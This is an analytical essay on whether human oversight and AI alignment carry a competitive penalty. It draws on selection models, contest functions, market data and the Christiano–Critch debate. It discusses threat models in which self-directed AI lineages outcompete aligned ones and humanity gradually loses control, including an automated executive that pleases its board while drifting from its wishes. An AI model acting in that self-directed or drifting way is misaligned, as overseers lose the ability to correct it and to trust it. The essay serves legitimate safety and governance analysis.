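Lo and Zhao report two results about speed that appear to conflict. In the first, alignment has no compensating benefit because people have stopped deciding which AI systems get copied, offer no rewards, and restore systems indiscriminately. A fully aligned lineage then incurs the growth penalty $c$ in every normal cycle. With a penalty of 5 percent and few failures, its size relative to a fully self-directed rival falls over 50 cycles to $0.95^{50}$, or about 0.077, of its starting value. If each cycle takes six months, the annual growth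 gap is about 0.10. A lineage that started level with its rival would have 7 percent of their combined total after 25 years and 1 percent after 45.

The other result comes from simulations in which people still mostly restore aligned systems. Lo and Zhao start with equal numbers of 101 types, ranging from never aligned to always aligned. People penalize self-directed behavior and reward aligned behavior for 40 cycles, then stop. In the three cases simulated, selection should eventually bring the aligned share down to 48, 38 and 20 percent, but over the 50 cycles after people stop, the average aligned share is still at least 87 percent. The median time to get within five percentage points of the final value ranges from 600 to 2,200 cycles, or 300 to 1,100 years at six months per cycle.

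The compounding formula accounts for both the fast case and the simulations. In the fast case, the rivals behave in opposite ways, so their growth rates differ by the full penalty $c$. In the simulations, the favored lineage mixes behaviors and has only a tiny advantage over lineages with nearly the same mix. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) shows in a simpler model that the growth a lineage loses increases with roughly the square of its distance from the best behavior, so selection is very weak near that behavior.

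In the earlier example, with $p = 0.02$, $c = 0.10$ and perfect accuracy, the best lineage is aligned 20 percent of the time. It gains about 0.051 per cycle on a lineage that is always aligned, and could grow from half of the total to 99 percent in about 90 cycles. It gains only 0.0019 per cycle on a lineage that is aligned 30 percent of the time, so the same change would take about 2,400 cycles.

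The favored lineage also starts out rare. Under the simulated penalty and reward, a lineage that is aligned 20 percent of the time multiplies only 76 percent as much in each normal cycle as an always-aligned one. After forty such cycles, the always-aligned lineage outnumbers it by nearly 60,000 to one. The partly aligned lineage then needs more than 200 cycles to catch up, so forty cycles of human control can have an effect that lasts several times as long.

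The fast case applies to the selection argument if some firms already prosper without any oversight. The slow case better describes competition between firms with similar policies. For example, a firm that reviews 30 percent of its AI's decisions, when 20 percent would be most profitable, may survive for a very long time.

### Inheritance, coordination and human response

All these times assume that behavior is inherited unchanged and spreads only through growth. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* tests how much this matters in a population where one member in 10,000 already has the best behavior for a changed environment. Selection alone takes about 145 generations to remove 99 percent of the lost growth. If the other members can also learn, closing a tenth of their remaining distance to the best behavior each generation, and pass on what they learned, it takes 22 generations. If they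 also generate and test one variant of themselves each generation, it takes about six.

Firms and developers learn, so the $4.6/g$ rule can greatly overestimate how long careful firms take to lose their share. Suppose there is no growth gap, but careful firms give up oversight at a continuous rate of 20 percent a year because they believe it is holding them back. Their share would fall from half to 1 percent in about twenty years.

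Boudry and Friederich add that AI developers borrow improvements from one another and sometimes replace a design wholesale, so lines of descent become tangled and natural selection "loses traction". A careful developer could copy what makes a careless rival efficient without becoming careless itself. In Harris's model, long-run success depends on how well a program's descendants do, so a program with an immediate disadvantage can still win if it designs better successors. A growth gap measured over one cycle may therefore be a poor predictor of the gap over the next ten.

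The insurance result also assumes that instances of the same lineage choose their actions independently. This is questionable because copies of one model may well respond to the same situation in the same way. Lo and Zhao also analyze the opposite extreme, where all instances in a lineage act alike in each cycle. A lineage then cannot insure itself by mixing, and selection favors either full alignment or none. In the example with perfect accuracy, full alignment is best when self-repair is below about 0.6 percent of human capacity, and no alignment is best above that. With independent instances, some alignment survives until self-repair reaches 20 percent. Coordination therefore makes the outcome better for people while AI depends on them completely, but much more fragile after that.

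The model also leaves out most of what people might deliberately do. Its calculations of erosion after control ends hold people's accuracy and generosity fixed, although 25 years is long enough to pass many laws. Boudry argues in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that developers already retrain their models against bad behavior, so such behavior reduces a model's success. He doubts this changes when many different users and companies do the selecting, since thousands of farmers with different preferences bred today's crops and dogs without a central plan.

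This is a reasonable objection to treating the penalty as fixed, but the response has to be accurate as well as deliberate. Lo and Zhao show that when developers evaluate their systems against the wrong target, searching harder for improvements only produces the wrong behavior sooner. Accuracy may also be hard to maintain. In the coevolution model, people who check which systems deserve help bear the burden of checking, while others share the benefit. If everyone benefits equally, selection among people eliminates the checkers, and the aligned systems lose their advantage. However, the model treats checking as an inherited human trait, whereas a government can tax everyone to pay for it.

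Lo and Zhao acknowledge several of these limits. They note that real selection works partly through the organizations that develop AI, that human institutions are more complicated than the two types of people they model, and that capable systems might anticipate selection instead of just undergoing it. They define alignment by what a system does, not by its aims, and they assume its effect on human population growth instead of deriving it from an economic model. Most of their results about the two populations together also assume that AI behavior adjusts immediately, an assumption that their own simulations show can be badly wrong.

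Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts. To test how sensitive the results are, they drew 400,000 combinations of parameters, with failure probabilities between 0.1 and 5 percent per cycle and alignment costs between 2 and 50 percent. Without rewards or self-repair, selection favored some alignment in 7.9 percent of the combinations and enough for human survival in 2.4 percent. A reward worth 20 percent of the normal yield raised the share with enough for human survival to 36.4 percent. More favorable ranges for failures, costs, accuracy and the alignment people need raised it to 99.7 percent, even without a reward. They warn against reading these figures as probabilities, because they chose the ranges for illustration. The chance of a shared failure is especially uncertain, since they know of no record of events that eliminated every AI instance without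 anyone restoring them.

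## Few rivals, luck and contests in which the winner takes all

The compounding formula assumes so many careful firms that their good and bad luck averages out, which it doesn't among a handful of laboratories. If two of four equally large laboratories keep people in charge, the careful share stays at 50 percent, rather than slipping to 47.5, until one of the two fails or changes its policy, and then it drops to 25 percent. Two great powers are a more extreme case, because a war could decide the contest in months, before a growth gap of a few percent a year had made much difference. With so few rivals, the penalty matters through its effect on the careful side's chance of losing.

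### Luck among four laboratories

The usual model of luck and advantage in a small group is the Moran process, which Patrick Moran proposed in 1958. The group always has $N$ members. At each step the model picks one member to copy, favoring the fitter ones, and the copy replaces a member picked at random. Among firms, this could mean that a company fails and a follower of another company's policy takes over its customers, or just that it imitates the other company. Suppose one member is $r$ times as likely to be copied as each of the others. *Amplifiers of selection for the Moran process* gives the chance that its type eventually takes over the whole group, provided anyone can replace anyone:

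$$\rho = \frac{1-1/r}{1-1/r^{N}}.$$

If one of four laboratories drops oversight and gains a 10 percent advantage, its policy has about a 29 percent chance of taking over, compared with 25 percent by luck alone if it had no advantage. In a market of 100 firms, the figures are about 9 percent and 1 percent. The same advantage multiplies the chance of a takeover by about nine among 100 firms, but by less than 1.2 among four. A lone unsupervised laboratory among four would need an advantage of about 84 percent to have an even chance of its policy taking over.

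Oversight is also more likely to come back in a small group. If one careful laboratory competes with three unsupervised ones, each with the 10 percent advantage, its policy still has a 22 percent chance of prevailing. With 99 such rivals, the chance falls to about seven in a million.

A small group is still not safe. If two of the four laboratories start out careful and two don't, the unsupervised policy spreads to all four 55 percent of the time with a 10 percent advantage and 50 percent of the time with none. Without an advantage, one policy or the other disappears after only about nine replacements on average. So proving that oversight carries no competitive penalty would lower the estimated chance of the unsupervised policy taking over by only 5 percentage points.

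The model exaggerates that risk in one way, because it never introduces new policies and so every group must end up uniform. Real laboratories can readopt oversight, and governments can require it. The exact odds also depend on the order of events and on who imitates whom. If a laboratory fails first and the survivors then compete for its place, the 29 percent falls to 27 percent. *Amplifiers of selection* is mainly about networks that give a fitter newcomer better odds than a well-mixed group does.

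### How decisive a contest is

Wars, elections and lawsuits have winners, and economists describe them with a contest success function, which converts each side's effort or strength into its chance of winning. In the most common version, due to Gordon Tullock, a side with strength $M_1$ beats a side with strength $M_2$ with probability

$$p_1 = \frac{M_1^{\,m}}{M_1^{\,m}+M_2^{\,m}}.$$

The exponent $m$ measures the contest's decisiveness. Jia and Skaperdas (2011), in *Technologies of Conflict*, describe it as a measure of noise. When $m$ is zero, both sides have the same chance of winning regardless of strength, and as $m$ grows without limit, the stronger side's chance approaches 1. A competitor with a 10 percent penalty has odds of $0.9^m$ to 1 of beating an otherwise equal rival.

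Few people have estimated $m$ for real conflicts. Hwang (2009), in *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation*, estimated it at 0.70 from 315 battles in seventeenth-century Europe and 3.42 from 188 World War II engagements. The table lists those values with some round numbers.

| Decisiveness $m$ | Chance of winning with a 10% penalty | Penalty that reduces the chance to 10% |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.70 (seventeenth-century battles) | 48% | 96% |
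| 1 | 47% | 89% |
| 3.42 (World War II engagements) | 41% | 47% |
| 5 | 37% | 36% |
| 20 | 11% | 10% |

At the exponents Hwang found, a 10 percent penalty is a minor disadvantage. An army would have to give up about half its strength before its chance of winning a World War II engagement fell to one in ten.

These estimates are rough. Hwang measured strength by the number of soldiers for the older battles, while the World War II data contain ratios of estimated combat power. Errors in measuring strength usually make an exponent look too small, so part of the rise from 0.70 to 3.42 may come from better measurement rather than deadlier weapons. Jia and Skaperdas add that the historians who compiled the main set of battle data knew who had won when they rated things like morale. Commanders also send reinforcements or withdraw them as a battle develops, so the result can also influence the measured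 strengths.

Numerical strength is also only one of the things that decide a battle. *On the Production of Victory* (2002) analyzes battles from 1600 to 1973 and concludes that numerical superiority remained crucial throughout. But in its estimates, as Jia and Skaperdas report them, better leadership raised an attacker's chance of success by about 45 percentage points and better morale by 27, while increasing the force ratio by one, such as from 2:1 to 3:1, added about 5. A state could lose more from one bad general than from a 10 percent penalty for human control.

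States fight more than one battle, though, and a series of contests is more decisive than any one of them. Suppose a war ends only when one side is $k$ victories ahead, and each battle has decisiveness $m$ regardless of what came before. The war then has decisiveness $mk$. With Hwang's 3.42 and a required margin of five victories, the exponent is about 17, and a side with a 10 percent penalty has a 14 percent chance of winning the war. The Moran process follows the same rule, and a disadvantage compounds more in a large market because the losing type must lose more times before it disappears. When half of the $N$ members start as each type, the exponent is $N/2$, which is 2 for four laboratories and 50 for a hundred firms.

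Some features of conflict favor the careful power instead. A power that only has to defend itself often has an advantage, which Jia and Skaperdas represent by multiplying one side's term in the formula by a constant. At an exponent of 3.42, a defensive advantage that multiplied the careful power's odds by 1.43 would cancel a 10 percent penalty. Jia and Skaperdas also describe versions of the formula that allow a draw. A draw may be the most likely result between two nuclear powers, and the careful one would survive it.

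A different formula makes the penalty more dangerous as a contest grows. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, objects that in Tullock's version a side that makes no effort loses everything to an opponent who makes the slightest, which isn't how surrender usually works. He proposes that the chance of winning may depend on the difference between the two sides' efforts:

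$$p_1 = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,k(M_2-M_1)}},$$

where $k$ now measures how much each unit of difference counts. At the value $k = 0.04$ that Hirshleifer uses in his examples, a side with 90 units against 100 wins 40 percent of the time. If both sides become ten times stronger, the handicap is still 10 percent, but the difference is 100 units and the chance falls to 2 percent. In Tullock's version it wouldn't change at all. If rivalry in AI worked like this, a penalty that was tolerable at today's scale could become fatal as spending grew.

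Hirshleifer thinks the ratio suits battles on open ground with good information, and the difference suits conflicts with refuges, poor information and tired victors. Hwang tested the two on the seventeenth-century battles with a combined formula, in which a parameter equals 0 if only differences matter and 1 if only ratios do. Hwang estimated the parameter at 1.13 (standard error 0.22), so the ratio version fits those battles much better. The same test is impossible on the World War II data, which record only ratios.

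### Lanchester's square law

The contest function leaves out how fighting works. During World War I, the engineer Frederick Lanchester modeled it directly. Let $x$ and $y$ be the numbers of units on two sides, and let $\varphi$ and $\kappa$ be the rates at which one unit of each side destroys enemy units. If every unit can fire at any enemy, losses on each side are proportional to the number of shooters on the other:

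$$\frac{dx}{dt}=-\kappa y,\qquad \frac{dy}{dt}=-\varphi x.$$

The quantity $\varphi x^2-\kappa y^2$ stays constant during the battle, so the first side wins if $\varphi x^2$ is larger than $\kappa y^2$ at the start. A side's strength is proportional to its effectiveness and to the square of its numbers, because a larger force both fires more shots and spreads the enemy's fire over more targets.

Suppose requiring human approval makes each of one side's drones 10 percent less effective. If both sides start with 1,000 drones, the supervised side loses all of them, and its opponent still has about 316. Yet the supervised side could have matched its opponent by starting with about 5 percent more drones ($1/\sqrt{0.9}$ times as many). A small penalty can decide an otherwise even battle, but the supervised side can offset it cheaply beforehand, as long as the enemy doesn't also buy more drones.

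The effect of a penalty depends on whether it reduces the number of drones or their effectiveness. If operators' wages leave money for only 900 drones, each one would have to be about 23 percent more effective to make up for the smaller number. Much larger losses of effectiveness are also hard to offset. A force whose drones are 99 percent less effective needs ten times as many, and no number is enough if the drones can do nothing while the enemy jams their signal.

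The square law fails when units can't concentrate their fire. If they fight one to one in a narrow space, or fire blindly into an area so that a larger force also offers more targets, a force's strength is proportional to its numbers rather than to their square. Offsetting a 10 percent loss of effectiveness then takes 11 percent more units. The law also fails if one side can catch the other divided. A force whose units are 10 percent less effective could win with only 75 percent of the enemy's total number if the enemy arrives in two equal halves, one after the other. Warships that exchange salvos of missiles need another model, since a few salvos may settle the fight before steady attrition has much effect.

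Hwang notes that two studies confirmed Lanchester's equations for the American capture of Iwo Jima in 1945, but an equation can describe the losses in one battle well and still predict poorly who wins most battles. Hirshleifer points out that Lanchester's law is the contest function with an infinite exponent, because the side with the larger adjusted force always wins. Hwang's estimate of the exponent is far lower, at 3.42. The law is therefore more useful for judging how many extra units an army needs to offset a penalty than for predicting that a careful army will lose.

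### How much inefficiency markets tolerate

Commercial competition is usually gentler than combat, and economists have measured how much inefficiency persists under it. Their main measure is total factor productivity, the output a producer gets from a given quantity of labor, capital and materials. In *What Determines Productivity?* (2010), Syverson ranked American factories within narrow industries by this measure. His later summary, *The Sources and Consequences of Productivity Differences* (2012), gives saw blade manufacturing as an example of such an industry. On average, the factory at the 90th percentile made 1.92 times as much as the one at the 10th from the same measured inputs. In China and India the ratio is above five.

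A 10 percent penalty looks modest against that spread. If the logarithm of productivity follows a bell curve, a typical factory that lost a tenth of its output would fall from the 50th percentile to about the 34th. A factory at the 90th percentile could lose 48 percent of its output and still match one at the 10th percentile, which is also still in business.

However, Syverson reports that more productive firms are more likely to survive in virtually every country, period and industry that economists have studied, and that the movement of business toward them accounts for a substantial part of overall productivity growth. The group of least productive firms therefore keeps changing, as some improve, some close and new ones arrive. A producer keeps on average between 60 and 80 percent of its productivity gap from one year to the next, so half the gap disappears within about one and a half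 to three years. A firm can catch up after a bad year or by fixing a poor layout, but if it is behind because it pays people to check its AI, it stays behind for as long as it keeps paying them, unless checking gets cheaper.

Part of the measured spread may come from unrecorded inputs and price differences rather than inefficiency. Productivity here means the output that measured inputs don't explain, so a factory with better machines or more skilled workers than the data show looks more efficient than it is. Most studies also measure output by revenue, which makes a firm that can charge high prices look productive. This can also hide differences in efficiency, because efficient producers often charge less. Losing 10 percent of output without saving on inputs would cost many firms more than their entire profit. They could afford it only by paying their workers or owners less, or by finding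 customers who would pay more.

The evidence on management is closer to the case of oversight, because it concerns practices that a firm could copy. Brynjolfsson, Foster and colleagues (2017), in *What Drives Differences in Management?*, surveyed 32,000 American factories and found that differences in management account for about a fifth of the spread in productivity, twice as much as information technology does. Forty percent of the variation in management was between factories *of the same firm*. If a company can run one factory well and another badly, firms probably won't all copy a rival's lack of oversight the moment it becomes profitable. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that competition is one driver of management practices, so firms may copy sooner where competition is fierce.

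### Would a 10 percent tax be prohibitive?

Selling access to an AI model could be one of those fiercer markets. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike judges that even a 10 percent performance tax might be prohibitive there, because a business that reaches a model through a programming interface can easily switch to another supplier. He expects that being 10 percent more expensive could lose a company many customers in the long run. His example is the image generator DALL·E 2, which OpenAI launched with cautious restrictions that blocked some legitimate uses. Two competitors with fewer restrictions, Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, were adopted more widely. Leike notes that this is only a correlation, because the products differed in other ways.

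The contest function can also give market shares, which helps show how strong the claim is. Suppose two suppliers offer equally good models and customers choose by value for money. If one supplier charges 10 percent more, the exponent has to be about 12 for its share to fall from a half to a quarter, and 23 for it to fall to a tenth. Both exponents are far above Hwang's figures for battles, though they aren't absurd for a product that customers can replace by editing a line of code. The exponent may be higher still in high-speed trading, where the fastest bid can take the whole trade.

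With an exponent of 12, a supplier that charged twice as much as its rival for the same quality would keep only about one customer in 4,000. Developers sell models at very different prices, and the expensive ones keep customers, but those models are usually better at something, so they don't test this prediction cleanly. Their sales do show that many buyers care about more than price. A bank that loses money whenever a model makes a mistake might ignore a 10 percent difference in price, while a company that uses a model to sort millions of emails might switch suppliers to save 2 percent.

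Leike's reasoning applies to one capability at a time, and an aligned model loses the customers who care about the capability the tax affects. A developer could therefore bear a heavy tax on a capability few customers want and lose little business. And if computing makes up half of what a customer pays, a 10 percent tax on Leike's scale raises the price by only 5 percent. At an exponent of 12, the supplier's share then falls from 50 percent to about 36 percent. That is a serious loss, but a company could survive it if its share stayed at that level. The loss would be much more dangerous if AI developers were in a contest with only one winner, because 36 percent would then be the careful developer's chance of having any influence at all.

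## Whether human values cost enough to be competed away

How much long-run influence a careful competitor loses depends on whether serving people keeps slowing it down. Several writers think it hardly would, because a competitor can pursue money and power as single-mindedly as its rivals and then use them for something better. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) generalizes this to the claim that, for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence over the distant future, a group of people with similar resources has an analogous strategy that gains them about as much. For example, their aligned AI can make the same investments as the unaligned one and put the money in a different bank account. So if people start with 99 percent of the world's resources, they should end up with about 99 percent of the influence.

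Christiano lists eleven ways this could fail. He thinks the most important is a failure of alignment, since people can't use an AI to gain influence if it won't work for them. Another is that people want things other than influence over the future. If an unaligned AI has 1 percent of the world's resources and invests all of it, while people invest only a tenth of their 99 percent, the AI's share of total investment is about 9 percent. Christiano regards this as a one-time loss, which the majority might recover by taxing savers. He concludes that the assumption isn't really true but is close enough to work with.

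### Expanding first and spending later

In 2012 the researcher Carl Shulman tested the idea on a very long competition, a race to settle the universe. His "Eudaimonians" want to fill it with people who lead rich, happy lives, while his "Locusts" want only to spread as fast as possible. Shulman argues that the Eudaimonians could expand nearly as fast as the Locusts if they waited until they reached the most distant accessible galaxies before devoting resources to good lives.

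The penalty then comes only from carrying the instructions. A probe that can build copies of itself needs an AI, star charts and a large technical library. Shulman guesses that an order to create good lives eventually, or to obey later messages from home, would increase this data by perhaps a billionth. Fuel, shielding and machinery would weigh far more than the data, so the order might slow the probe by only a trillionth. At that rate, when the Locusts had traveled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind, and random differences in the spacing of stars would matter more than this gap.

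In an infinite universe, even this penalty would leave the slower civilization with a vanishing fraction of space. Suppose the two civilizations start at the same moment from homes $a$ light-years apart, the slower one's speed is lower by a fraction $p$, and each star goes to whoever reaches it first. The slower civilization then gets a ball of space that extends at most about $a/p$ light-years from its home, and the faster one gets everything outside. If the homes are 10 light-years apart and $p$ is a trillionth, the ball is about 10 trillion light-years across.

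However, the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies away too fast for anyone to catch them. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, puts the limit at about 4.7 billion parsecs, or 15 billion light-years. If $D$ is that limit, the slower civilization's share of the reachable volume is

$$\frac12-\frac38\cdot\frac{pD}{a},$$

as long as $pD$ is no larger than $a$. With Shulman's trillionth, the Eudaimonians get 49.94 percent. If he underestimated the penalty a hundredfold, they still get 44 percent. But at one part in 1.5 billion their share falls to an eighth. A limit on distance thus protects the slower side just as a deadline does in the compounding formula, though in a race this long the tolerable penalty is still extremely small.

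The argument also assumes that the Eudaimonians start with as many resources as their rivals. Sandberg finds that when two groups launch from the same place at the same time, each knowing the other's plans, the one with more resources can claim everything. It uses its extra energy to send equally heavy probes to the same destinations faster. The advantage disappears only when both groups reach a physical limit on speed, such as the speed above which dust would destroy a probe. A handicap that people accept on Earth before launch could therefore put them at a far greater disadvantage than the instructions their probes carry.

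### Burning resources for speed

The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, had given a much bleaker picture of the same race. In his model, colonists land at an "oasis" such as a star, build up resources there, and launch seeds toward other oases. Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty oasis, so the first to arrive takes it. If colonists at the front had more than one surviving successor each, some could pull ahead by giving up part of that growth to launch sooner or fly farther. This continues until there is no growth left to give up and, on average, only one of the seeds from each oasis survives to settle another.

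Hanson (2008), in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, expects life on the frontier to be harsh, with the leading colonists spending little on luxuries and ignoring what becomes of an oasis once their seeds have left. This outcome requires colonists with varied values, little coordination between them, and a very long competition. Hanson claims only at least a 5 percent chance that his assumptions will apply well to at least 5 percent of our descendants. Shulman doubts that values would vary by accident, because computers can compare copies and correct errors far more reliably than living cells can.

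Hanson accepted much of Shulman's reasoning when he commented on it. He agreed that a civilization that controls a large part of the initial front can keep a large part of whatever nobody burns. But it has to compete as aggressively as everyone else and use an oasis only after the front has moved too far ahead for that oasis to help, which Hanson thought would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a person who has it. His reply is fair if people know how to give an AI a lasting goal, but then the penalty is tiny only if they have already solved alignment.

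Even if the Eudaimonians keep half the universe, they may have to burn much of it to do so. Suppose two civilizations each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second galaxy by burning some of what they own. Each one's share of the second galaxy equals its share of the total burned, which is Tullock's contest function with a decisiveness of 1. In equilibrium, each burns a quarter of a galaxy, half of what it owned, and they split the second galaxy evenly. The two civilizations still have equal shares, so neither's values are competed away, but both are poorer than if they had agreed to split the second galaxy.

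If the prize were a billion galaxies, each side would burn everything it owned, but this would waste only about a billionth of the total. So the waste is small if colonists make a few very long jumps, and large if they launch another short jump from every place they settle. Hanson assumes that no seed can reliably travel a million light-years in one trip. Sandberg considers probes that can cross between galaxies directly, and finds that even very fast expansion takes few resources compared with the space it reaches. But he warns that rivals who have reached the speed limit might send huge numbers of extra probes, each with a small chance of winning, and that nobody can enforce an agreement on colonists who are out of contact.

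Coordination also doesn't help against a rival that wants the waste. Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*, points out that two civilizations that both want to *use* galaxies would gladly agree to stop burning them, but real Locusts would refuse. He thinks the best futures would probably require people to prevent such values from gaining power, and he worries about how much control that would take. One commenter on the talk gave an 80 percent chance that defense is easier than attack in space, and so estimated that leaving Locusts unrestrained would lose about 20 percent of the future's value.

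### The savings example

Christiano applied this reasoning to Earth in a 2021 exchange with Critch about the production web. He argued that an aligned company could automate completely, join the same network of trades and produce just as efficiently, so he saw no reason for it to stop passing the proceeds to its shareholders. Critch answered that organizations with no plan except to acquire more resources tend to beat those that want something else, such as good relationships between people and their children. Christiano agreed that they would win, but "very, very slowly". He wrote that if the world saves 99 percent of its income on average and one group saves only 95 percent, that group's share will fall by about half while the economy grows 10,000-fold.

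The fall is actually smaller. If growth is proportional to saving, the group grows at 95/99 of the world's rate, so it gives up a fraction $\varphi = 1 - 95/99$, or about 4 percent, of its growth. While the world economy grows by a factor $G$, the group grows by $G^{1-\varphi}$, and its share is multiplied by $G^{-\varphi}$:

$$10{,}000^{-0.0404} = e^{-0.0404\times 9.21} = e^{-0.372} \approx 0.69.$$

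The group therefore loses about 31 percent of its share. It would lose half of it only after the economy had grown by a factor of about 28 million, so Christiano's example supports his conclusion better than he realized.

The same formula shows how large a sacrifice of growth a group can afford.

| Growth given up ($\varphi$) | Share kept after the economy grows 100-fold | Share kept after it grows 10,000-fold |
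|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 95% | 91% |
| 4% | 83% | 69% |
| 10% | 63% | 40% |
| 25% | 32% | 10% |
| 50% | 10% | 1% |

The group Christiano describes saves far more than people do now. He put the global saving rate at about 25 percent. A group that kept saving at that rate while the average was 99 percent would have only a thousandth of its original share after 10,000-fold growth.

But people who are getting richer don't have to spend a constant fraction of their income to live well. Suppose a group's wealth earns a return $r$ and the group spends a *fixed* amount each year, equal to a fraction $c$ of its starting wealth. It will fall behind an identical group that spends nothing, but the shortfall levels off at a fraction $c/r$ of the other group's wealth. Spending 1 percent of starting wealth every year reduces the group's eventual wealth by a tenth at a 10 percent return, and by a hundredth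 at a 100 percent return. Fixed spending is therefore a level cost that shrinks as growth gets faster. This supports Christiano's claim that people could have a rapidly rising quality of life for a small fraction of what they initially own, provided they own something.

He adds that taxes already move much more than this from people who save a lot to people who save little. Low-tax countries might attract the savers, but he expects this effect to be even slower than that of the difference in saving, and to matter less than what wars typically confiscate.

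### Critch's early phase

Critch accepted that supporting people would cost very little in the long run. He disagreed about the period soon after AI becomes able to run companies, when many companies are competing and none can risk falling behind. At first, in his account, an automated chief executive meets regularly with the human board, whose corrections keep its decisions closer to what the board wants. The meetings are slow, so the board tells it to carry on without them, even after it warns that its decisions will suit the board less well. Every board wishes the others would stop dropping these meetings, but no one arranges a deal, partly because antitrust law discourages competitors from making one.

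Christiano replied that this executive is misaligned, because an AI that keeps its owners happy from day to day while drifting away from what they really want has the fault that alignment research is supposed to prevent. Critch preferred to treat alignment as a matter of degree, and thought it unsafe to round a degree of alignment close to 1 up to 1, because 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. Christiano did not object to treating alignment as a matter of degree, but held that Critch's story is dangerous only to the extent that its AIs are misaligned.

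They disagreed partly about what to call the same cost, since the meetings are needed only if the executive drifts. Another participant suggested that the two men might be imagining different meetings. The checking might take a small team a couple of days, or it might require a large fraction of the effort that went into training the system.

In the table, a careful company keeps 83 percent of its share if the meetings lower its growth rate by 4 percent while the economy grows 100-fold. If they halve its growth rate, it keeps 10 percent, and it doesn't recover the rest when better technology makes the meetings unnecessary. For Critch to be right about the early phase, the penalty must therefore be a large fraction of growth, but it doesn't have to last once the economy has grown a great deal.

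The early phase could also be short in calendar time. A 100-fold expansion takes about 150 years at 3 percent annual growth, but only about three months if the economy doubles every two weeks, which Hanson thought in 2008 might begin to happen within this century.

### The advantage of uniform values

Christiano repeatedly asked Critch what would put a culture devoted to power ahead in the first place. Critch replied that other cultures would copy it or invest in it, which explains how a lead might spread but not where it comes from. Misaligned AI could give the culture a lead, but Critch had assumed that the culture's machines do what its members want. Christiano suggested that Critch might really have in mind an argument by Wei Dai, and Critch thought this quite likely.

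Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, argues that companies stop growing when they become too hard to coordinate. Employees want different things, so companies lose money to monitoring and office politics, and these costs rise faster than the number of employees. A company staffed by copies of one artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work), all aligned with its chief executive, would avoid nearly all of these costs. It could keep growing and absorb other industries. Dai thinks some countries might put their whole productive economy under one AGI and outcompete countries that refuse.

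This advantage doesn't require bad values. Dai's AGI could be perfectly aligned with a supreme leader, or with a small group that agrees on everything. The penalty falls on societies that divide power among people who disagree, so it would remain even if aligning an AI with one person didn't make the AI any less competitive. Alignment with little competitive penalty may therefore not be enough, although Dai doesn't estimate how large the advantage would be.

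Christiano had already discussed this possibility in 2019 and wasn't very worried. People with different values can pool their resources and then divide the proceeds, or hold a lottery for control of them, without agreeing on how to use them. Their penalty is then only the efficiency they lose because these arrangements are imperfect. He also doubted that the argument fits the production web, whose companies compete with one another. An American manufacturer that gave its discoveries to Chinese ones for free would lose business, even if they all valued production. Critch answered that automated companies would be better at negotiating, so two monopolies might well agree to charge each other less. That is possible, but companies that serve people could make the same agreement.

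### How much a great power can afford

Shulman, who joined the 2021 exchange, argued that governments could stop such a race even if the penalty was large. He put the annual output of the United States, its NATO allies and Japan at more than $40 trillion, and China's at more than $14 trillion. Such powers, he said, regulate companies and invade small countries for much weaker reasons than the threat of human extinction. If their AI advisers are honest, they will tell leaders that an unregulated race is likely to kill everyone, including the leaders themselves. Because there are only a few such powers, they can bargain with each other and accept a large competitive penalty while staying ahead of smaller competitors.

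The size of that penalty depends on the rival. A $14 trillion economy that gave up half its output would still be seven times as large as a $1 trillion one. If the penalty instead cut its annual growth rate by 10 percentage points, the smaller economy would catch up in about 26 years. Shulman noted that this could change if AI let tiny firms or countries match the superpowers before anyone could stop them.

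Critch was less confident. He gave at least a 10 percent chance that, within this century, two or more cultures would each gradually give up control of their technology until humanity died out. He put the chance of a single system taking over the world at no more than about 3 percent. Shulman thought that reasonably good alignment would remove most of the risk, though he conceded that the United States and China might still wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks.

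The great powers have much less room to accept a penalty when competing with each other than with small rivals. By Shulman's figures, the American-led bloc could give up 65 percent of its output before it fell level with an unrestrained China. China is already behind, so any penalty it accepted alone would widen the gap.

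## Races in which safety costs time

If the first developer to build a sufficiently powerful AI system gains a lasting advantage, the competitiveness penalty is a delay. Testing a model, retraining it or holding it back takes weeks or months, and a rival that skips these steps may finish first. A careful developer can still win if the delay is shorter than its lead over the next competitor.

### Trading safety for capability

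*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models $n$ teams racing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and $\mu$ and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). The team with the highest score, which is capability minus $s$, wins. The winner's AI works with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at $1-e$, where $e$ is the enmity between teams. When $e$ is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Full precautions lower a team's score by 1, which is $1/\mu$ of the range of possible capabilities.

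Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that reduces its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$ raises its chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning in a rival's place is worth $se$ to it. But it would have won anyway with probability $1/n$, and in those cases it has added $\varepsilon$ to the chance of disaster. The gain and loss balance when

$$s=\frac{\mu}{en}.$$

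Teams therefore take full precautions as long as the penalty for doing so is at most $1/(en)$ of the range of capability. With full enmity, this break-even penalty is half the range for two teams and a fifth for five.

Knowing more makes the teams less careful. When each team knows only its own capability, the weak ones take more risks. When every team knows everyone's capability, the outcome depends on the leader's lead $\Delta$ over the runner-up. If the leader's safety is $s$, the runner-up can overtake it by reducing its own safety to just under $s-\Delta$. Winning would then be worth just under $s-\Delta$ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth $s(1-e)$. The leader can therefore raise its safety only to $\Delta/e$ before the runner-up starts to compete. With full enmity ($e=1$), the leader can take full precautions only if its lead is at least as large as the slowdown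 they cause.

The table shows the chance of disaster with full enmity when full precautions cost a quarter of the range.

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 20% |
| Their own capability | 8% | 33% |
| Everyone's capability | 23% | 45% |

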